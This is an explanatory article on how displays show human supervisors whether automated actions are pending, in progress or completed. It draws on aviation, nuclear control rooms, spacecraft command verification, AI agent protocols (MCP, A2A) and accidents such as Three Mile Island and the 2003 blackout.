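# Showing human supervisors whether automated actions are pending, in progress or completed

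## Supervising automation and the states an action passes through

Automated systems now perform many actions that people once performed by hand, and often the person only watches a display and steps in when something looks wrong. An autopilot holds an airliner level, a control system starts up a nuclear plant in stages, and a satellite works through commands from a ground station. An AI agent, which is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, can edit files or place orders while its user does something else. In each case, the person is a supervisor, someone who oversees the automated system and may approve, redirect or stop its actions.

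What a supervisor should do at a given moment depends on action status, meaning how far a single automated action has progressed from request to effect. An action ordinarily has one of three statuses. A pending action is waiting in a plan, in a queue or for someone's approval, and has not begun to take effect. An action in progress has begun but has not reached its intended result. A completed action has ended and reached its intended result. A supervisor who mistakes a pending action for a completed one moves on too early, and one who mistakes a completed action for a pending one may order it twice.

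### Watching instead of doing

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. The person no longer performs the action and so loses the information that came from performing it. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, give the example of steering a car. A driver who keeps to the lane by hand sees the car's position on the road and feels the forces in the steering wheel. When a system keeps the lane automatically, the driver may still see the car's position but no longer feel those forces. Paper mills went through a larger version of this change when operators who had relied on the vibrations, sounds and smells of the plant floor moved into control rooms. Lee and Seppelt write that such a move at best forces operators to learn the plant again through new cues, and at worst leaves them with instruments that lack what they need to diagnose a fault.

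The display has to make up for that loss, and one person's display often has to cover a lot of work. Lee and Seppelt note that automation lets 8 to 12 people run the kind of cargo ship or tanker that needed 30 to 40 four decades earlier.

Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, distinguishes three roles a person can have in relation to a machine. Someone who controls it directly is in the loop. Someone with no control over it, or no feedback from it, is out of the loop, like a person who sets a coffee maker's timer and goes to bed. A supervisor is on the loop, letting the machine do the work but ready to take over. Barshi, who studies pilots and controllers at NASA, considers this the difficult role, and asks the reader to imagine supervising the coffee maker all night. The machine would need to indicate its current state, and the supervisor would need to know the sequence of states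 to predict the next change and the conditions under which it might fail to happen.

Barshi concludes from this that designers should make a supervised system show its state, any change of state that is about to occur, and any case in which the conditions for that change are missing. The last item is easy to leave out, and a display that omits it can correctly show that an action is waiting without showing that what it is waiting for cannot happen.

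### Norman's argument about feedback

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), a paper for a Royal Society meeting that appeared in print in 1990, Donald Norman argued that automated equipment gave the people in charge too little feedback about what it was doing. Norman, then a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, was disputing a common diagnosis of failures in automated systems, that there is too much automation. In his view, the equipment worked well in normal conditions, but when conditions went beyond what it could handle, the lack of feedback left people in no position to take over.

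Two of his three cases involve autopilots. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power from its outer right engine. The autopilot corrected for the resulting pull to the right until it could correct no further. The aircraft then rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. In the other case, a crew member noticed that a fuel tank was emptying when it should not have been. The captain then saw that the control wheel was cocked to one side, and the crew switched off the autopilot and found the aircraft about 2,000 pounds out of balance from a fuel leak. Until then the autopilot had been holding the wings level without alerting the crew.

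Norman included the third case because automation was not at fault. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while approaching an airport on Cape Cod. The first officer called out that the aircraft was too low, and the captain did not answer. But this captain hardly ever answered, so the first officer did not realise that he was incapacitated and possibly already dead. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated, pointed to a simulator study at United Airlines in which captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew member needed between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

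Norman then proposed a pair of thought experiments. In one, a captain hands control to an autopilot, and in the other, to a first officer who flies by hand. To the captain, both are a kind of automation. The first officer would probably mention needing more and more correction to hold the aircraft straight, and the captain would start looking for a cause. The autopilot makes the same corrections without reporting them. On this view, the two cases involve the same amount of automation and differ only in feedback.

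Norman argues that designers leave out useful information for human supervisors because the automation works without it. A designer whose job is to build a device that controls some function has finished when the device controls it, and information for a human observer looks like an extra until the device fails.

Norman himself raised a weakness in this argument. The crews technically did have feedback, because these autopilots physically turned the same control wheel the pilots used, and anyone could have seen it move. Norman took part in an informal re-enactment of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, and the second officer again missed the position of the wheel, although he had read the accident report. "Lack of feedback" is therefore too broad, and it is more accurate to say that the crews lacked a signal anyone was likely to notice in the middle of other work. The evidence is also thin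 by experimental standards, since it consists of a few incidents that Norman selected and two imagined flights. It does establish that people can lose track of a process with or without automation, and that a sign somewhere in the cockpit may not be enough to prevent this.

Norman wanted automation to give continual, unobtrusive feedback, as a good crew does in conversation, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to build it. He thought alarms that sound when a single instrument crosses a threshold were a good example of how not to do it. A programmer could easily write a monitor for one known problem, such as growing correction by the autopilot, but the next problem would involve some other system. In later writing about self-driving cars, Norman added that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because supervisors come to expect it to work.

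### Operation by consent and by exception

How much a supervisor needs from a status display depends on what the automation may do without asking. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets out five levels of automation in its *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700, Revision 3, July 2020), which its staff use to review control rooms. The guidelines do not bind plant owners. O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010) explain in *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* that they adapted the scale from earlier work by Charles Billings.

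1. Manual operation: people perform every task.
2. Shared operation: the automation performs some tasks and people perform the others.
3. Operation by consent: the automation acts when operators direct it to, and they monitor it closely and approve its actions.
4. Operation by exception: the automation runs essentially by itself unless it meets a specified situation. Operators approve critical decisions and may intervene.
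5. Autonomous operation: the automation performs everything. Operators monitor it and act as a backup where that is feasible and permitted.

Most of the difficulty with status arises at levels 3 and 4. Under operation by consent, the automation acts only after a person approves. Under operation by exception, it acts unless a person intervenes, or stops only when it meets a condition it cannot handle. The NRC illustrates the difference with reactor start-up, which some new designs divide into several sequences. Under operation by consent, the automation performs one sequence and stops, and the operator verifies the result before authorising the next. Under operation by exception, the automation verifies its own work and starts the next sequence, stopping to notify the operator only if something unexpected happens.

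Suppose a screen in that control room reads "sequence 3 complete". If the automation works by consent, the plant is waiting for the operator to make the next move, but if it works by exception, sequence 4 is already running. The message is true in both cases but calls for opposite responses, so the operator has to know which level of automation is in force. This can be difficult because the level can change within the same plant. The NRC describes systems in which an operator's decision or a predefined condition changes it. O'Hara and colleagues describe a computerised procedure that normally runs a set of steps and then pauses, but that operators can switch to a lower level to control each step themselves.

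Operation by exception also changes what an uneventful screen means. Under operation by consent, a long quiet spell suggests that an action is waiting for approval, whereas under operation by exception it can mean either that actions are succeeding or that the display has frozen.

### Following one command to a spacecraft

Spacecraft controllers have had to be exact about whether an action is pending, in progress or completed, because they cannot inspect the spacecraft in person. The main European rules come from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a joint body of the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry associations. Its *Telemetry and telecommand packet utilization* (2016) defines the messages that pass between ground and spacecraft and groups them into numbered services. Service 1, request verification, covers what controllers learn about each command.

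Every command, or "request", carries four flags, one each for acceptance, start, progress and completion. A raised flag means the spacecraft should report success at that stage. The request then goes through several checks.

On-board software first routes the request towards the program that will execute it. The software may check that the request was not corrupted in transmission, that its destination exists and that the device there is switched on. If a check fails, the software discards the request and sends a failed-routing report, numbered (1,10). There is no report for successful routing.

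When the request reaches its destination, the spacecraft runs acceptance checks, such as whether the service it needs is available. The spacecraft reports success as (1,1) and failure as (1,2), and discards any request that fails. An accepted request is still pending because it has not begun to take effect.

Next the service checks the preconditions for execution. If they hold, execution starts and the report is (1,3). If not, processing stops and the report is (1,4).

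A request may contain several steps. For each step, the service checks the conditions and issues a progress report, (1,5) for success or (1,6) for failure. Mission designers can choose to report failures only in the final report instead. A failed step does not by itself end the procedure ECSS defines, so later steps may still run.

At the end, the service checks any post-conditions the designers specified. It reports successful completion as (1,7). If the post-conditions do not hold, or if any step failed, it reports failed completion as (1,8).

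This tells the ground far more than whether an action is pending, in progress or completed, but two gaps remain. One concerns the report of successful completion. In a note to the 2016 text, ECSS warns that this report shows only that the service has checked every post-condition in the request's verification profile, and that it "does not necessarily mean that the request execution is successful." Its meaning depends on which post-conditions the designers chose to check, and it may mean very little for a request that has none.

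The other gap is that the ground cannot tell what silence means. The spacecraft reports failures regardless of the flags, but it reports successes only when the flags are set to request them. If it sends nothing, it may have carried out the request with the flags unset, it may never have received the request, or its report may have been lost on the way back. Every on-board program that executes requests must be able to report acceptance, but the ability to report execution is optional, and some programs lack it. For those programs, acceptance is the last verification report the ground will get.

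ECSS is preparing a revision. According to ECSS (2024), the public review of its draft, *Telemetry and telecommand packet utilization* (2024), ran from 12 December 2024 to 28 February 2025. Bourdoux, Mevi and Peña Hidalgo (2025) still presented the update as upcoming in *Telemetry and telecommand packet utilization*, a talk at the European Space Agency that October. The draft keeps the same stages and report numbers but adds counters, which the 2016 text did not define, for how many requests have passed and failed routing and acceptance. These help at least partly with silence, because a controller who has sent ten requests and finds only nine counted knows that one did not get through. A new note also specifies that aborting a request during execution produces a failed-completion report. The ground therefore gets a definite answer about aborted requests, but it receives the same kind of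 report for a deliberate stop and for a fault, unless the accompanying failure code distinguishes them.

### Three published models side by side

Two current protocols for AI agents address the same problem. The Model Context Protocol governs how an AI application calls outside tools. Its extension for slow tool calls, described in Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, gives each call a task whose status the caller can check periodically. A2A covers work that one agent hands to another. Google introduced it in April 2025 and transferred it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page on tasks defines the states of an A2A task.

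| Situation | Spacecraft requests (ECSS, 2016) | Tool calls (Model Context Protocol, July 2026 version) | Agent tasks (A2A, in Google Cloud's documentation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received, not begun | Successful acceptance | No separate state; a new task normally shows "working" | Submitted |
| Under way | Successful start, then a report for each step | Working | Working |
| Waiting for a person or caller | None in service 1 | Input required | Input required |
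| Refused | Failed routing or failed acceptance | No task status | Rejected |
| Ended with the intended result | Successful completion | Completed | Completed |
| Ended with an error | Failed start or failed completion | "Completed" if the tool returned the error, "failed" if the protocol did | Failed |
| Stopped on request | Not specified; failed completion in the 2024 draft | Cancelled | Canceled |
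| Partly done | Failed steps, reported separately or with failed completion | None | None |
| Replaced by a newer order | None | None | None |
| Cannot tell | No report arrives | None | Unspecified |

The three models agree on the middle stages of an action but differ on its beginning and end. The spacecraft standard describes steps in the most detail. Only A2A has a label for what the Google Cloud documentation calls "an unknown or indeterminate state". It also has a label for refusal, which the documentation defines as the agent's decision not to perform the task.

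The meaning of the labels in the error row recently changed. In the earlier Model Context Protocol reference for C# programmers, a tool call that returned an error ended as "failed". In the newer Model Context Protocol guide, the same call ends as "completed", and "failed" covers only errors in the exchange of messages. *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) describes this as a clearer separation between the two sorts of error. It is clearer for a programmer, because the call ran and returned an answer that contains the error. But a supervisor who sees "completed" next to a database migration will take it to mean that the migration worked. A display that copies the protocol's status without opening the result would show the same word for a successful migration and one that returned an error. Two tools on different versions of the protocol could also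 show opposite words for the same event.

### States that short lists leave out

Five more states have to go somewhere, and a display with only three labels will squeeze them into one of those.

A failed action has ended without achieving its intended result. If the display has no label for failure, it will probably show the action as "in progress" indefinitely or as "completed".

A cancelled action is one that somebody stopped before it finished, and its effects up to that point may remain. The request to cancel is itself an action with its own status. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server must acknowledge a cancellation request but need not stop the work, so the task may still end as "completed". The program that sent the request may delete its record of the task as soon as it sends the request, in which case it will have no record of how the task ended.

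An action is partly completed when it has ended with only some of its intended effects. For example, an agent might send 40 of 60 invoices and then stop. If this job were labelled "failed", the supervisor might run the whole job again, and 40 customers would get a second invoice.

An action is superseded when a newer order replaces it before it finishes, as when a pilot selects a new altitude while still climbing to the old one. The old action did not fail and nobody explicitly cancelled it, but it will not complete, however long a supervisor waits. None of the three models includes this status, though the Model Context Protocol extension covers a smaller case by advising servers to ignore answers to a superseded question.

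Unknown status means that the system cannot currently determine whether the action took effect. Displays tend to show this as "failed", which can cause harm. Retrying is often reasonable after a failure, but when the outcome is unknown it may repeat a payment or a dose that has already gone through, so the supervisor needs to check first. The tool-call protocol also fails to separate the two states clearly. A server may mark a task as failed at any point after its time limit has run out, so the label can mean either that the work went wrong or only that the time limit passed.

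### Four kinds of ambiguity

Even a full list of states can mislead if the signals that show them have more than one reading. That happens in four ways.

- One signal covers two states. Example: a tool call that is waiting in a server's queue and one that is running both show "working".
- A label leaves open whether it describes the command or the effect. Example: a screen shows "cancelled" once the server has acknowledged the order to cancel, while the work carries on.
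- The information is old. Example: a chart shows a ship on course by projecting forward from a satellite fix that is a day out of date.
- Someone reads silence as a state. Example: the first officer on Cape Cod took an unanswered call for the captain's usual manner.

More states help only with the first of these. Even a specific label may describe an order instead of its result, depending on how the system verifies each stage. To tell how old a status is, supervisors need a time next to it. The Model Context Protocol extension records when each task last changed, but this helps supervisors only if the display shows it. To interpret silence, they need some regular sign that the channel still works.

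These kinds can also occur together. The ship in the example was the cruise liner Royal Majesty, which lost its satellite signal and began estimating its position from speed and heading. Lee and Seppelt report that the crew followed the electronic chart for more than 24 hours while the error grew. The chart did not show the quality of its data, so estimated and measured positions looked alike, and the crew took the lack of a warning as a sign that all was well. Lights on the shore and a change in the colour of the water contradicted the chart, but the crew did not act on either, and the ship ran aground.

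## Where status information comes from: commands, acknowledgements and measurements

A display can get the status of an action in three ways. A commanded status is based on the command alone, on the assumption that a device told to close has closed. An acknowledged status comes from a message the receiving device sends back about what it has done. A measured status comes from a sensor or record of the effect that does not depend on the command. All three can appear as the same word on a screen or the same lamp on a panel, so a supervisor has to know the source of a status to judge how far to trust it.

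### One command, out and back

When an operator in a control room presses a button to close a distant valve, the console sends a signal to the valve. The console could display "closed" at that moment, because it has a record of the order. This commanded status is correct as long as everything between the console and the valve works. If the cable is broken, or the valve jams or has no power, the display will still show "closed".

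When an operator sends a signal to move a valve, a controller beside the valve replies. The reply shows that the cable carrying the signal isn't broken, but what else it shows depends on what the controller checked before replying. If the controller replies on receipt, the operator learns only that the command arrived. If it replies after running the motor for the usual time, the operator learns that the motor ran, but the valve may not have moved. The completion report in the 2016 ECSS standard has the same weakness.

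Measured statuses come from sensors, such as a switch that trips when a valve stem reaches the end of its travel, or a downstream flow meter whose reading drops to zero. These statuses can also be wrong, because a switch can stick and a sensor that loses power may leave its last reading on the screen. A sensor may also measure something slightly different from what matters. If debris holds the valve slightly open, for example, the switch and the flow meter may disagree, because the switch detects the stem's position and the meter detects flow.

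ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025), the European standard on what a spacecraft must let its controllers see and do, requires that controllers be able to determine the spacecraft's condition without relying on the history of commands sent to it. Status must come from direct measurements on the working units, and controllers should not have to derive it from secondary effects. A note adds that direct measurement is particularly essential for on-board switches. For functions that could permanently harm the mission if they went wrong, the standard requires at least two independent measurements.

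It also covers cases where a working sensor can mislead. A gyroscope's output is random when its power is off, so controllers need the power status to interpret the reading. A current pulse that fires an explosive device may start and finish between two samples, so the spacecraft must store the event and report the stored value. When a command loads a number into a device's register, the spacecraft must report back the exact number now loaded, which confirms what the register contains but not what the device then does with it.

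### Three checks on a spacecraft command

*Advanced Telecommand Verification* describes three checks that the European Space Agency's control software, SCOS2000, can make to determine whether a command has worked. Armitage and Kalicharan, who wrote the paper, work at Terma, a company that makes its own control system.

One way to check whether a command was carried out is to look for an expected value in telemetry. Engineers specify which reading the command should affect, what value it should reach and a time window. The software compares the first sample after the window opens with the expected value. This works with any spacecraft that sends telemetry. Its weakness, as Armitage and Kalicharan point out, is that the reading doesn't refer to the command. If a heater comes on after a command to switch it on, the command may have caused this, or a thermostat may have done so at about the same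 time. If the heater was already on, the check will pass even if the command never arrived.

Another check relies on an explicit report tied to the command, such as the acceptance and completion messages in the 2016 ECSS standard. A report almost always refers to a single command, which it identifies by a number from a counter. Two commands can share a number if the counter returns to zero and repeats numbers while the software is still waiting for a report. This happened on a major science mission that had reduced the counter's range while storing many commands on board. Reports also take up transmission capacity, and the spacecraft has to be built to send them.

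SCOS2000 can also raise an alarm when a reading changes without a command, a check some systems call "change on command only". After a controller sends a relevant command, the reading may change within a set window. Any change after the window closes counts as an error until someone sends the command again. Armitage and Kalicharan do not give a weakness for this check, but its logic implies two. If a valve ignores a closing command, the reading does not change, so there is no alarm. The check also misses an unrelated change that happens to fall inside the window.

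The checks therefore cover different faults, so it makes sense to combine them, especially at the end of an action. SCOS2000 makes this awkward because it allows only one type of verification at each stage. To get both a completion report and a telemetry reading, several missions have used the last progress stage for the reading. This works, but a controller who is new to the mission may mistake that test of the result for a progress report. Armitage and Kalicharan suggest that an extra final stage might have been better.

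A new command can also prevent the software from verifying an earlier one. Suppose a controller orders an antenna to point to 10 degrees and then, before the software has verified the order, to 20 degrees. The software may never receive a reading of 10 degrees, but calling the first command a failure would be misleading. SCOS2000 marks it as "superseded", a status that neither the ECSS request reports nor the two AI agent protocols have. This status means only that the software can no longer usefully check whether the antenna reached 10 degrees.

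### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

For more than two hours in 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania mistook a commanded status for a measured one. Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, reconstructed the first 150 minutes of the accident for an NRC inquiry. They built a full-scale mock-up of the control room from photographs, and the crew on duty that morning walked them through its actions.

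At about 4 a.m. on 28 March, the plant's second reactor lost the water supply to its steam generators, and the turbine shut down. Less heat was now leaving the reactor's cooling water, so the pressure in it rose. At 2,255 pounds per square inch, a relief valve opened, as it should have, to let out some coolant. The reactor shut down within seconds and the pressure fell. At 2,205 pounds, the control system signaled the relief valve to close by cutting power to the small pilot valve that operated it. But the relief valve stayed open, and the reactor kept losing coolant.

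The control room had one red lamp for this valve, labelled "Light on - RC-RV2 open". The lamp came on when the control system signalled the valve to open and went out, as it did in this case, when the system signalled it to close. The lamp therefore showed the command, although its label described the valve's position. According to Malone and colleagues, inadequate training and procedures had conditioned the operators to take an unlit lamp to mean that the valve was closed, when it meant only that the control system was not signalling the valve to open. They note that the lamp's design violated a provision of a US military design standard, which barred designers from using an unlit lamp to show that something was complete and required a change on a display to reflect "functional status rather than results of control actuation alone".

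The water level then began to climb in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the cooling system's pressure, and passed its normal upper limit about three and a half minutes into the accident. Malone and colleagues assume that an operator checked the lamp at about this time and ruled out the relief valve. The crew had learned in training to avoid letting the pressuriser fill completely, so a minute later they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost coolant. But the level was a poor guide to how much coolant remained. NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) notes that there were large voids elsewhere in the system by the time the operators reduced the flow.

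Several other signs pointed to an open valve, but the operators had reasons to discount them:

- The valve's discharge pipe was at about 280°F, while the pipes from the neighbouring safety valves were at about 220°F. But the valve had been leaking before the accident and had just opened, so the crew expected a hot pipe. Nobody had told them how hot was too hot, or how quickly the pipe should cool, and it had no flow meter.
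- The valve discharged into a drain tank, and 15 minutes into the accident the tank's safety disc burst under the pressure. Water then flooded the sump of the reactor building. The tank's instruments were on a panel outside the main operating area and made no chart recording, so an operator who went to look could see the current values but not the trend.
- The crew had another explanation for the water in the sump, because one steam generator seemed to have a leaking tube. When they isolated it, the pressure in the building fell slightly, which appeared to confirm this.
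- Reactor pressure stayed low although the pumps were adding water at the normal rate. But the emergency procedures described a loss of coolant as low pressure together with a low pressuriser level, and the level was high.

About 138 minutes into the accident, the operators compared the pipe temperatures again, suspected the relief valve and shut a block valve to isolate it. The pressure in the building dropped immediately and the reactor pressure began to rise. The relief valve had been stuck open for roughly that whole time, and Malone and colleagues think that significant parts of the reactor core had been uncovered before the operators isolated the valve.

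How much the lamp contributed to this is debatable. Malone and colleagues, who worked for a human factors company, blamed equipment, procedures and training instead of the operators. The President's Commission on the accident called inappropriate operator action the major factor in making it serious, but listed control room design among the causes of that action. The NRC bulletin, issued eight days after the accident, listed six human, design and mechanical failures without mentioning the lamp, though it told owners of similar reactors to instruct their operators not to rely on the pressuriser level alone. The lamp matters because it made the innocent explanations easier to believe. A hot pipe is good evidence of an open valve, but it is less persuasive to someone who thinks an instrument has just shown that the valve is closed.

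The NRC's action plan after the accident addressed the lamp. NRC's *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements* records that item II.D.3 required all plants with operating licences and all applicants for them to show the position of these valves in the control room. The NRC's later clarification, NUREG-0737 (1980), accepted a reliable position detector on the valve or a reliable indication of flow in the discharge pipe, either of which would have given the crew a measured status. Similarly, US aviation rules do not accept a selector switch's position as an indication of an autopilot's mode.

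### What the wrong belief about a lamp costs

An illustrative calculation shows how much can depend on which signal turns on a status lamp. The figures do not describe Three Mile Island or any real valve.

Suppose a valve sticks open on 2% of closing commands. A lamp driven by the command goes out whether or not the valve closes, so when the lamp goes out, the chance that the valve is open is still 2%.

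If a position switch that is right 99% of the time controls the lamp instead, the lamp correctly shows "closed" for 9,702 of the 9,800 closed valves and wrongly shows "closed" for 2 of the 200 open ones. Only 2 of its 9,704 "closed" indications are false, or about 0.02%.

The operator then notices that the discharge pipe is hot. Suppose this is 20 times likelier when the valve is open than when it is closed. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

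odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × 20

With the command-driven lamp, the odds that the valve is open rise from 200:9,800 to 4,000:9,800, a probability of about 29%. With the position switch, they rise from 2:9,702 to 40:9,702, a probability of about 0.4%. The table adds a second sign of the same strength.

| What the operator has seen | Chance the valve is open, command-driven lamp | Chance the valve is open, position switch |
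|---|---|---|
| Indication of "closed" | 2% | 0.02% |
| The same, and a hot pipe | 29% | 0.4% |
| The same, and a second sign as strong as the hot pipe | 89% | 8% |

An operator who wrongly believes that a position switch controls the lamp will put the chance of an open valve at 0.4% after touching the hot pipe, when it is really 29%. The operator will reasonably look for another cause of the heat, and will still think an open valve unlikely after a second warning, when it is by far the best explanation. The only error in this reasoning is the belief about the lamp, so interpreting the other instruments more carefully may not help.

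The calculation assumes that the signs are independent of each other once the valve's position is known. Real signs often share a cause, and two that do provide less evidence than the table suggests. Signs may also be weak. For example, if a leak often keeps the pipe hot, the pipe might be only three times as likely to be hot when the valve is open as when it is closed. Finding it hot would then raise the probability from 2% to only about 6%.

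### When no reply comes

An operator who sends a command and gets no reply cannot tell whether the command was lost, the device failed or only the reply was lost. Waiting longer helps only if the reply is late. The operator can ask the device for its current state, and the answer may show which happened, but the request or the answer can also be lost.

A timeout means only that the system has stopped waiting. It does not indicate what the device did, so a display must be able to show "unknown" after a timeout, preferably with the last confirmed status and its time.

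Some timeouts come from mistakes about when to expect a result. The software has to allow for the time a signal takes to reach the spacecraft and return, and Armitage and Kalicharan warn that this can vary a great deal on a real ground network and radio link. They advise against very strict limits, but longer ones leave more commands unresolved at once. In their example, a controller sends 100 commands a second with a 30-second verification limit and a 10-second signal delay, so the software has to track about 4,000 commands at a time.

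Verification is harder to time for commands that are stored on board for later. SCOS2000 moves the verification window to the scheduled time, but most European Space Agency missions let controllers delete or reschedule commands after storing them. If the ground software does not track these changes, it will expect a result at the wrong time. Terma's system lets engineers write scripts that update its copy of the schedule. Armitage and Kalicharan propose that the ground also predict commands that a spacecraft issues to itself, so that the software can verify those too. They acknowledge that an imperfect prediction would cause false warnings, and that an operator might struggle to tell whether the satellite or the prediction was at fault. They suggest showing predicted commands in a different colour as a reminder that either could be wrong. They also warn that timers can drift apart, because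 a small error in each cycle adds up until every check comes too early or too late.

Designers cannot prevent every lost reply, but they can make it safer to repeat a command. Under ECSS rules, repeating a command must not permanently damage any on-board function. A command must also have the same meaning throughout the mission, which rules out a command that switches a heater on the first time and off the next. If the spacecraft is already in the state a command requests, it must acknowledge the command as a success. A controller who hears nothing after sending "heater on" can therefore send it again without switching the heater off. An order to pay an invoice or give a dose of a drug is not safe to repeat unless designers make it so, for example by giving each order an identifier so that the receiver can recognise a repeat.

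### Old readings and a silent alarm system

Readings go out of date when data stops arriving and the screen keeps showing the last value. ECSS requires that controllers be able to determine when the spacecraft sampled each status reading. It also requires automatic functions on board to use only valid readings, which excludes, for example, those left over from equipment that has since been switched off. Human supervisors need the same protection, and a display can provide it by marking a reading as unknown once it is too old to rely on.

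A stopped alarm display is harder to notice, because a working one also shows nothing new for long periods. An alarm system failed unnoticed before the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's final report, published in April 2004, traced the start of the blackout to northern Ohio and the utility FirstEnergy. At 2:14 p.m. the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stalled while processing an alarm, and later alarms piled up behind it. Measurements from the grid kept arriving, but the operators no longer got alarms when those measurements showed a problem, and nothing on their screens indicated that the alarms had stopped.

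Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three of the region's high-voltage lines sagged into trees and switched off. FirstEnergy's operators received no alarm for any of them, though they did get phone calls from outside the company about trouble on the grid. A neighbouring utility had called at 2:32 p.m. about a line that had briefly switched off, but the operators had no alarm or log entry for it. They took the lack of alarms as evidence that their own system was in order.

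FirstEnergy's computer staff received a different signal, an automatic page alerting them to a server failure. The server running the alarm software failed at 2:41 p.m., and its backup failed 13 minutes later. The technicians had the main server running again by 3:08 p.m., but the alarms were still not working, and the technicians did not check with the control room. Operators and technicians first discussed the alarm failure at 3:42 p.m., after the third line had gone out of service.

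A regular signal that the alarm system was working could have exposed the failure much earlier, but only if the signal depended on the alarm software. A signal from the server would have looked normal between 2:14 and 2:41 p.m., and again after the restart, while the alarm software was stalled. A test alarm sent through the same software as real alarms, and shown on the operators' screens at known intervals, would have stopped appearing when the software stalled.

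## Pending actions: armed, scheduled or awaiting approval

Pending actions differ in what starts them. An armed action starts when a condition is met, such as an aircraft reaching a radio beam. A scheduled action starts at a set time, and an action awaiting approval starts when a person approves it. A screen can label all three "pending", but if the supervisor does nothing, armed and scheduled actions can still start, while an action awaiting approval keeps waiting.

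In each case the supervisor needs to know what will happen, what it will happen to, what will trigger it, when it will happen, and how to prevent it. The entries below are invented examples.

| | Armed | Scheduled | Awaiting approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will happen | Backup pump will start | Server will restart | Bank will send $40,000 |
| To what | Cooling loop B | Payroll database | Account of a named supplier |
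| Trigger | Pressure below 60 bar (now 71) | The clock | A second manager's approval |
| When | Depends on the pressure | 02:00, in 3 hours 10 minutes | On approval; request lapses at 17:00 |
| How to prevent it | Disarm the pump | Delete or move the entry | Reject the request |

The system usually cannot give a time for an armed action, so the next best thing is to show how close the trigger is, as the pressure reading does here. NRC guidelines call for displaying the status of any conditions that must be met before automation can begin, partly so that operators can understand why it has not started when it should have. They also call for an alert when an automatic start fails, for example if a feedwater pump does not start within a preset time after receiving its signal. Without that alert, operators could not tell whether the pump had failed to start or was still waiting.

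Scheduled actions are easy to forget. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, notes that navigation data a crew enters before taxiing may not affect the aircraft until many hours into the flight, and that people are less likely to catch an error the longer this delay is. Relief pilots may also have taken over by then. A pending entry should show who made it and when, because the person watching may never have seen it.

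For an action awaiting approval, the first two rows are usually the difficult ones. The approver has to know what the system will do, which may differ from what the requester intended.

### Armed and active autopilot modes

Airliners show armed actions on the flight mode annunciator, a strip on the main flight display that lists the autopilot's modes. An active mode is controlling the aircraft now, and an armed mode will take over when its condition is met. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) reproduces a generic display from NASA research that puts active modes in green on the first line and armed modes in white on the second. Position and colour both show which modes are active and which are armed, so a pilot who misses one cue still has the other. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2024), requires aircraft to indicate the current mode, including any armed modes and transitions.

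An approach to a runway shows how this works. The aircraft has to join the localizer, a radio beam that marks the runway's centreline. *Flight Mode Annunciator (FMA)*, a general guide, describes the basic sequence, and FlyByWire's *Third Column*, which documents an airliner for a flight simulator, adds a separate label for joining the beam. With FlyByWire's colours, the pilot sees the following:

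1. The aircraft flies a heading that will take it to the beam. "HDG" appears in green, and no turn is pending.
2. The pilot arms the localizer mode. "LOC" appears in blue, while "HDG" stays green. The aircraft keeps to its heading, and the turn onto the beam is now pending.
3. The aircraft reaches the beam and begins to turn. "LOC*" appears in green in place of "HDG". The turn is in progress.
4. The aircraft settles on the centreline. "LOC" appears in green. The turn is complete, and the autopilot is now following the beam.

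The letters "LOC" appear both before and after the turn, so a pilot who reads only the letters could mistake a pending turn for a completed one. Colours also differ between manufacturers. In Garmin's *Flight Director Modes*, armed modes are white and active ones are green. When an armed mode becomes active, its label moves to the active field and appears in inverse green and black for ten seconds. Rosenkrans quotes similar FAA advice from 2006, which suggested boxing or flashing the new label briefly, for example for 10 seconds. The current edition of that guidance is FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014). Even with such cues, pilots miss many mode changes.

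The armed label doesn't show whether the trigger can occur, although Barshi asked designers to show this. If the aircraft's heading runs parallel to the beam, "LOC" will stay blue indefinitely, and the pilot has to look at the map to see why. Airbus (2022) advises crews to monitor the controls and displays actively so they can anticipate the whole sequence of mode changes. The pilot therefore has to predict the changes by remembering which mode follows which and under what conditions.

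*Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display* (Vakil, 1996) describes a display, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that drew the aircraft's vertical path and marked the current mode, the modes expected next and the transitions between them. Airline pilots flew seven simulator scenarios based on known kinds of mode confusion. They did significantly better with the display in some types of scenario. It made no measurable difference where another instrument already showed the relevant information, and it did not worsen performance in any scenario. The display seems to have helped by supplying missing information, which is a reason to find out what supervisors cannot already see before adding a preview.

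### How much notice is enough

Sometimes a system announces an action and then carries it out unless somebody objects. This is level 6 on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of supervisory control, which *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) reproduces. At this level, the automation gives the supervisor "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". At level 5, the automation acts only if the supervisor consents.

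The scale does not specify how long that restricted time should be. The NRC guidelines say that when the level of automation is about to change without the operator's request, the operator should have adequate time to override the change. For automatic mode changes, they ask for one notice beforehand and another when the change happens. "Adequate" can be written as a condition:

notice given > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + system's stopping time

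The last term is the easiest to overlook. A system may need several seconds to receive a stop order and cancel the pending action. If the supervisor is far away, the notice and the stop order also take time to arrive.

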